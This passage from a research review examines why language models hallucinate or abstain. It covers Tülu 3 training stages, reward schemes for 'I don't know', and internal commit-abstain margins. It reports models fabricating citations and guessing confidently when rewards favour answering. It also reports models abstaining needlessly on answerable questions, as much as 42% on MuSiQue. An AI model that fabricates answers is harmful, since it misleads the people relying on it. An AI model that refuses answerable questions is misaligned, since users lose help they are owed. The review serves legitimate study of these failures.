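The distinction matters less for deciding whether hallucination comes from missing facts or from pressure to answer, because a learned tendency to comply with requests, even without the necessary facts, is itself a form of pressure to answer.

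None of the four prompts supplied documents, and Naboulsi leaves retrieval to future work. Adding retrieval would show how much of the fabrication comes from missing information. For an obscure source, the experimenter could supply its catalogue record. If the model invented citations because it lacked the real one, fabrication should then largely disappear. For a source that doesn't exist, a search could only return near matches, and a model that still invented the source would be showing pressure to answer. The request for two citations allows a clearer test, in which the experimenter supplies one real source and checks whether the model makes up the second.

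### Other comparisons of training stages

Other studies of the Tülu 3 models show that the effects of post-training vary. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that confident errors in the 8-billion-parameter model increased 13.7-fold between the base model and the final version, to 3.83% of the test. They rose from 1.16% to 2.79% during preference optimisation, so in this study the later stages contributed more than supervised fine-tuning. But post-training also concentrated more of the model's probability on its first choice, so some low-confidence errors could have become confident ones without any increase in the total number of errors.

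Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention tended to improve with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation in most of their scenarios. But on questions that left out necessary details, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The same training can apparently teach a model to decline some unanswerable questions and to fill in missing details in others. As one remedy, they suggest including more underspecified questions in the fine-tuning data.

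*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares models before and after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long written reasoning. Hallucination rates on three benchmarks were much higher after the training. One of these benchmarks gives the model two candidate answers and counts false judgements, so a higher rate there could reflect worse judgement rather than a greater willingness to answer.

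### Changing the reward

Experiments that change the reward give the strongest evidence that training can determine when a model answers. Many use GRPO, a method in which the model generates a group of responses to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average.

*TruthRL* (2025) compares a reward for correct answers alone with one that also scores false answers −1, so that abstaining scores higher than answering falsely. Training with the first reward quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, while training with the second preserved a meaningful amount. This is direct experimental support for the claim by Kalai and colleagues that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from such scoring.

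Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for "I don't know" directly. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 questions. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention a reward r, which they changed between runs. As with the earlier scoring rule, answering pays when its expected reward (here 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right) is at least r, so

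p ≥ (1 + r)/2.

The next table gives this threshold and the results on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The researchers added "I Don't Know" as a fifth choice.

| Reward r | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
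| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

The results broadly match the calculation. With r at −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained. With r at 0.3, Qwen abstained on 41% of questions and Granite abstained on all of them. Granite was right only about 47% of the time before training, so abstaining was the safer choice unless it could identify the questions it was likely to get right.

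Raising r from −0.5 to 0.3 removed 29 of Qwen's wrong answers per hundred questions and about 13 of its correct ones. The gain is smaller relative to the original model, which could already abstain. It answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly, and abstained on 7.3%. Training with r = 0.3 removed 17.0 of that model's wrong answers per hundred questions and 17.4 of its correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a correct answer does good.

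Wrong answers fell from 29% to 18% of the questions Qwen attempted, so it learned to choose which questions to decline. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in these figures may be due to chance.

The method worked less well on open-ended mathematics. With r at −0.25, Granite's wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%, but only because it solved more problems. It abstained on 0.03% of problems before training and on none afterward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces, so it had almost no abstentions to strengthen.

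Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned Granite on medical questions, replacing a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems with r at −0.5, it gave 35% correct answers, 26% wrong answers and 39% abstentions. Compared with the original model, wrong answers fell by 28 percentage points and correct answers by 11. A version taught to abstain specifically on questions it had answered wrongly did worse, with 21.3% correct and 33.7% wrong. About 60% of that version's training examples were abstentions, which the researchers suspect was too many.

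Granite's complete abstention on the medical questions resembles a problem that *KARL* (2026) describes. A group of responses to a hard question may contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If abstaining scores higher than answering wrongly, training then pushes the model to abstain more. Once every response is an abstention, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing further.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to avoid this in agents that can search. It sets a separate abstention reward for each question, based on 1 minus the agent's estimated chance of success, so abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the agent usually fails. It also adjusts the reward during training to discourage excessive abstention. For the fixed reward described earlier, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a relative drop in accuracy of less than 15%.

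### Failure of control or imperfect signal?

A model that lacks the facts might answer because it can't tell that they are missing, or it might answer despite having a usable warning signal. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a signal inside ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Before producing each token (a word or part of one), a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all the others as the start of an answer. The margin for a question x is

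Δ(x) = highest answer score − highest abstention score.

The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining if it is negative. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning its top answer token was about 26 times as likely as its top abstention token (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

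AUROC measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. The mean was 0.811, compared with 0.5 for chance, so the margin ranked about four in five such pairs correctly. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with averages from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

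The study used questions with and without supplied text. KUQ asks questions that nobody can answer, such as open research problems, and supplies no text. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage, which lacks the answer in the unanswerable cases. MuSiQue supplies several documents and makes a question unanswerable by removing one of those needed. These are the averages over the ten models:

| Dataset | Text supplied | AUROC | Unanswerable, but leaned towards answering | Answerable, but leaned towards abstaining |
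|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | No | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the unsupported answers as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. They argue that the parts of the model that promote answering tend to act early, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to override them.

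However, the models also leaned towards abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions, slightly more often than they leaned towards answering the unanswerable ones. A general push to answer should mostly produce answers to unanswerable questions, as it did on SQuAD 2.0 and KUQ, but on MuSiQue the models were much too cautious. Strengthening the parts that favour abstention cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Because the signal is so imperfect, moving the threshold mainly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

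There is also some evidence for a failure of control. The researchers trained a small classifier on the contributions of the parts that most affected the margin. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margin, so the models contained information that their decisions didn't fully use. But most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The reported accuracies imply that unsupported answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples in the same datasets, and its advantage shrank from 12.2 points to 6.9 on two datasets it hadn't seen.

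Naboulsi found a comparable signal for invented citations in Tülu 3 8B. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated fabricated from real citations with an AUROC of 0.886 on new questions. One trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434 on the same task, no better than chance. The first result shows that the activations contain information related to fabrication, but not that the model can use it to avoid fabricating citations.

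Nguyen and colleagues tested no base models, so their study can't show whether post-training created the tendency to answer. Measuring the margin at each stage of Tülu 3 would help test this. If post-training raised the margin by a similar amount for answerable and unanswerable questions, the AUROC would stay the same while unsupported answers increased. This would suggest that the model had learned a push to answer. If the AUROC fell instead, post-training would have weakened the signal that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.
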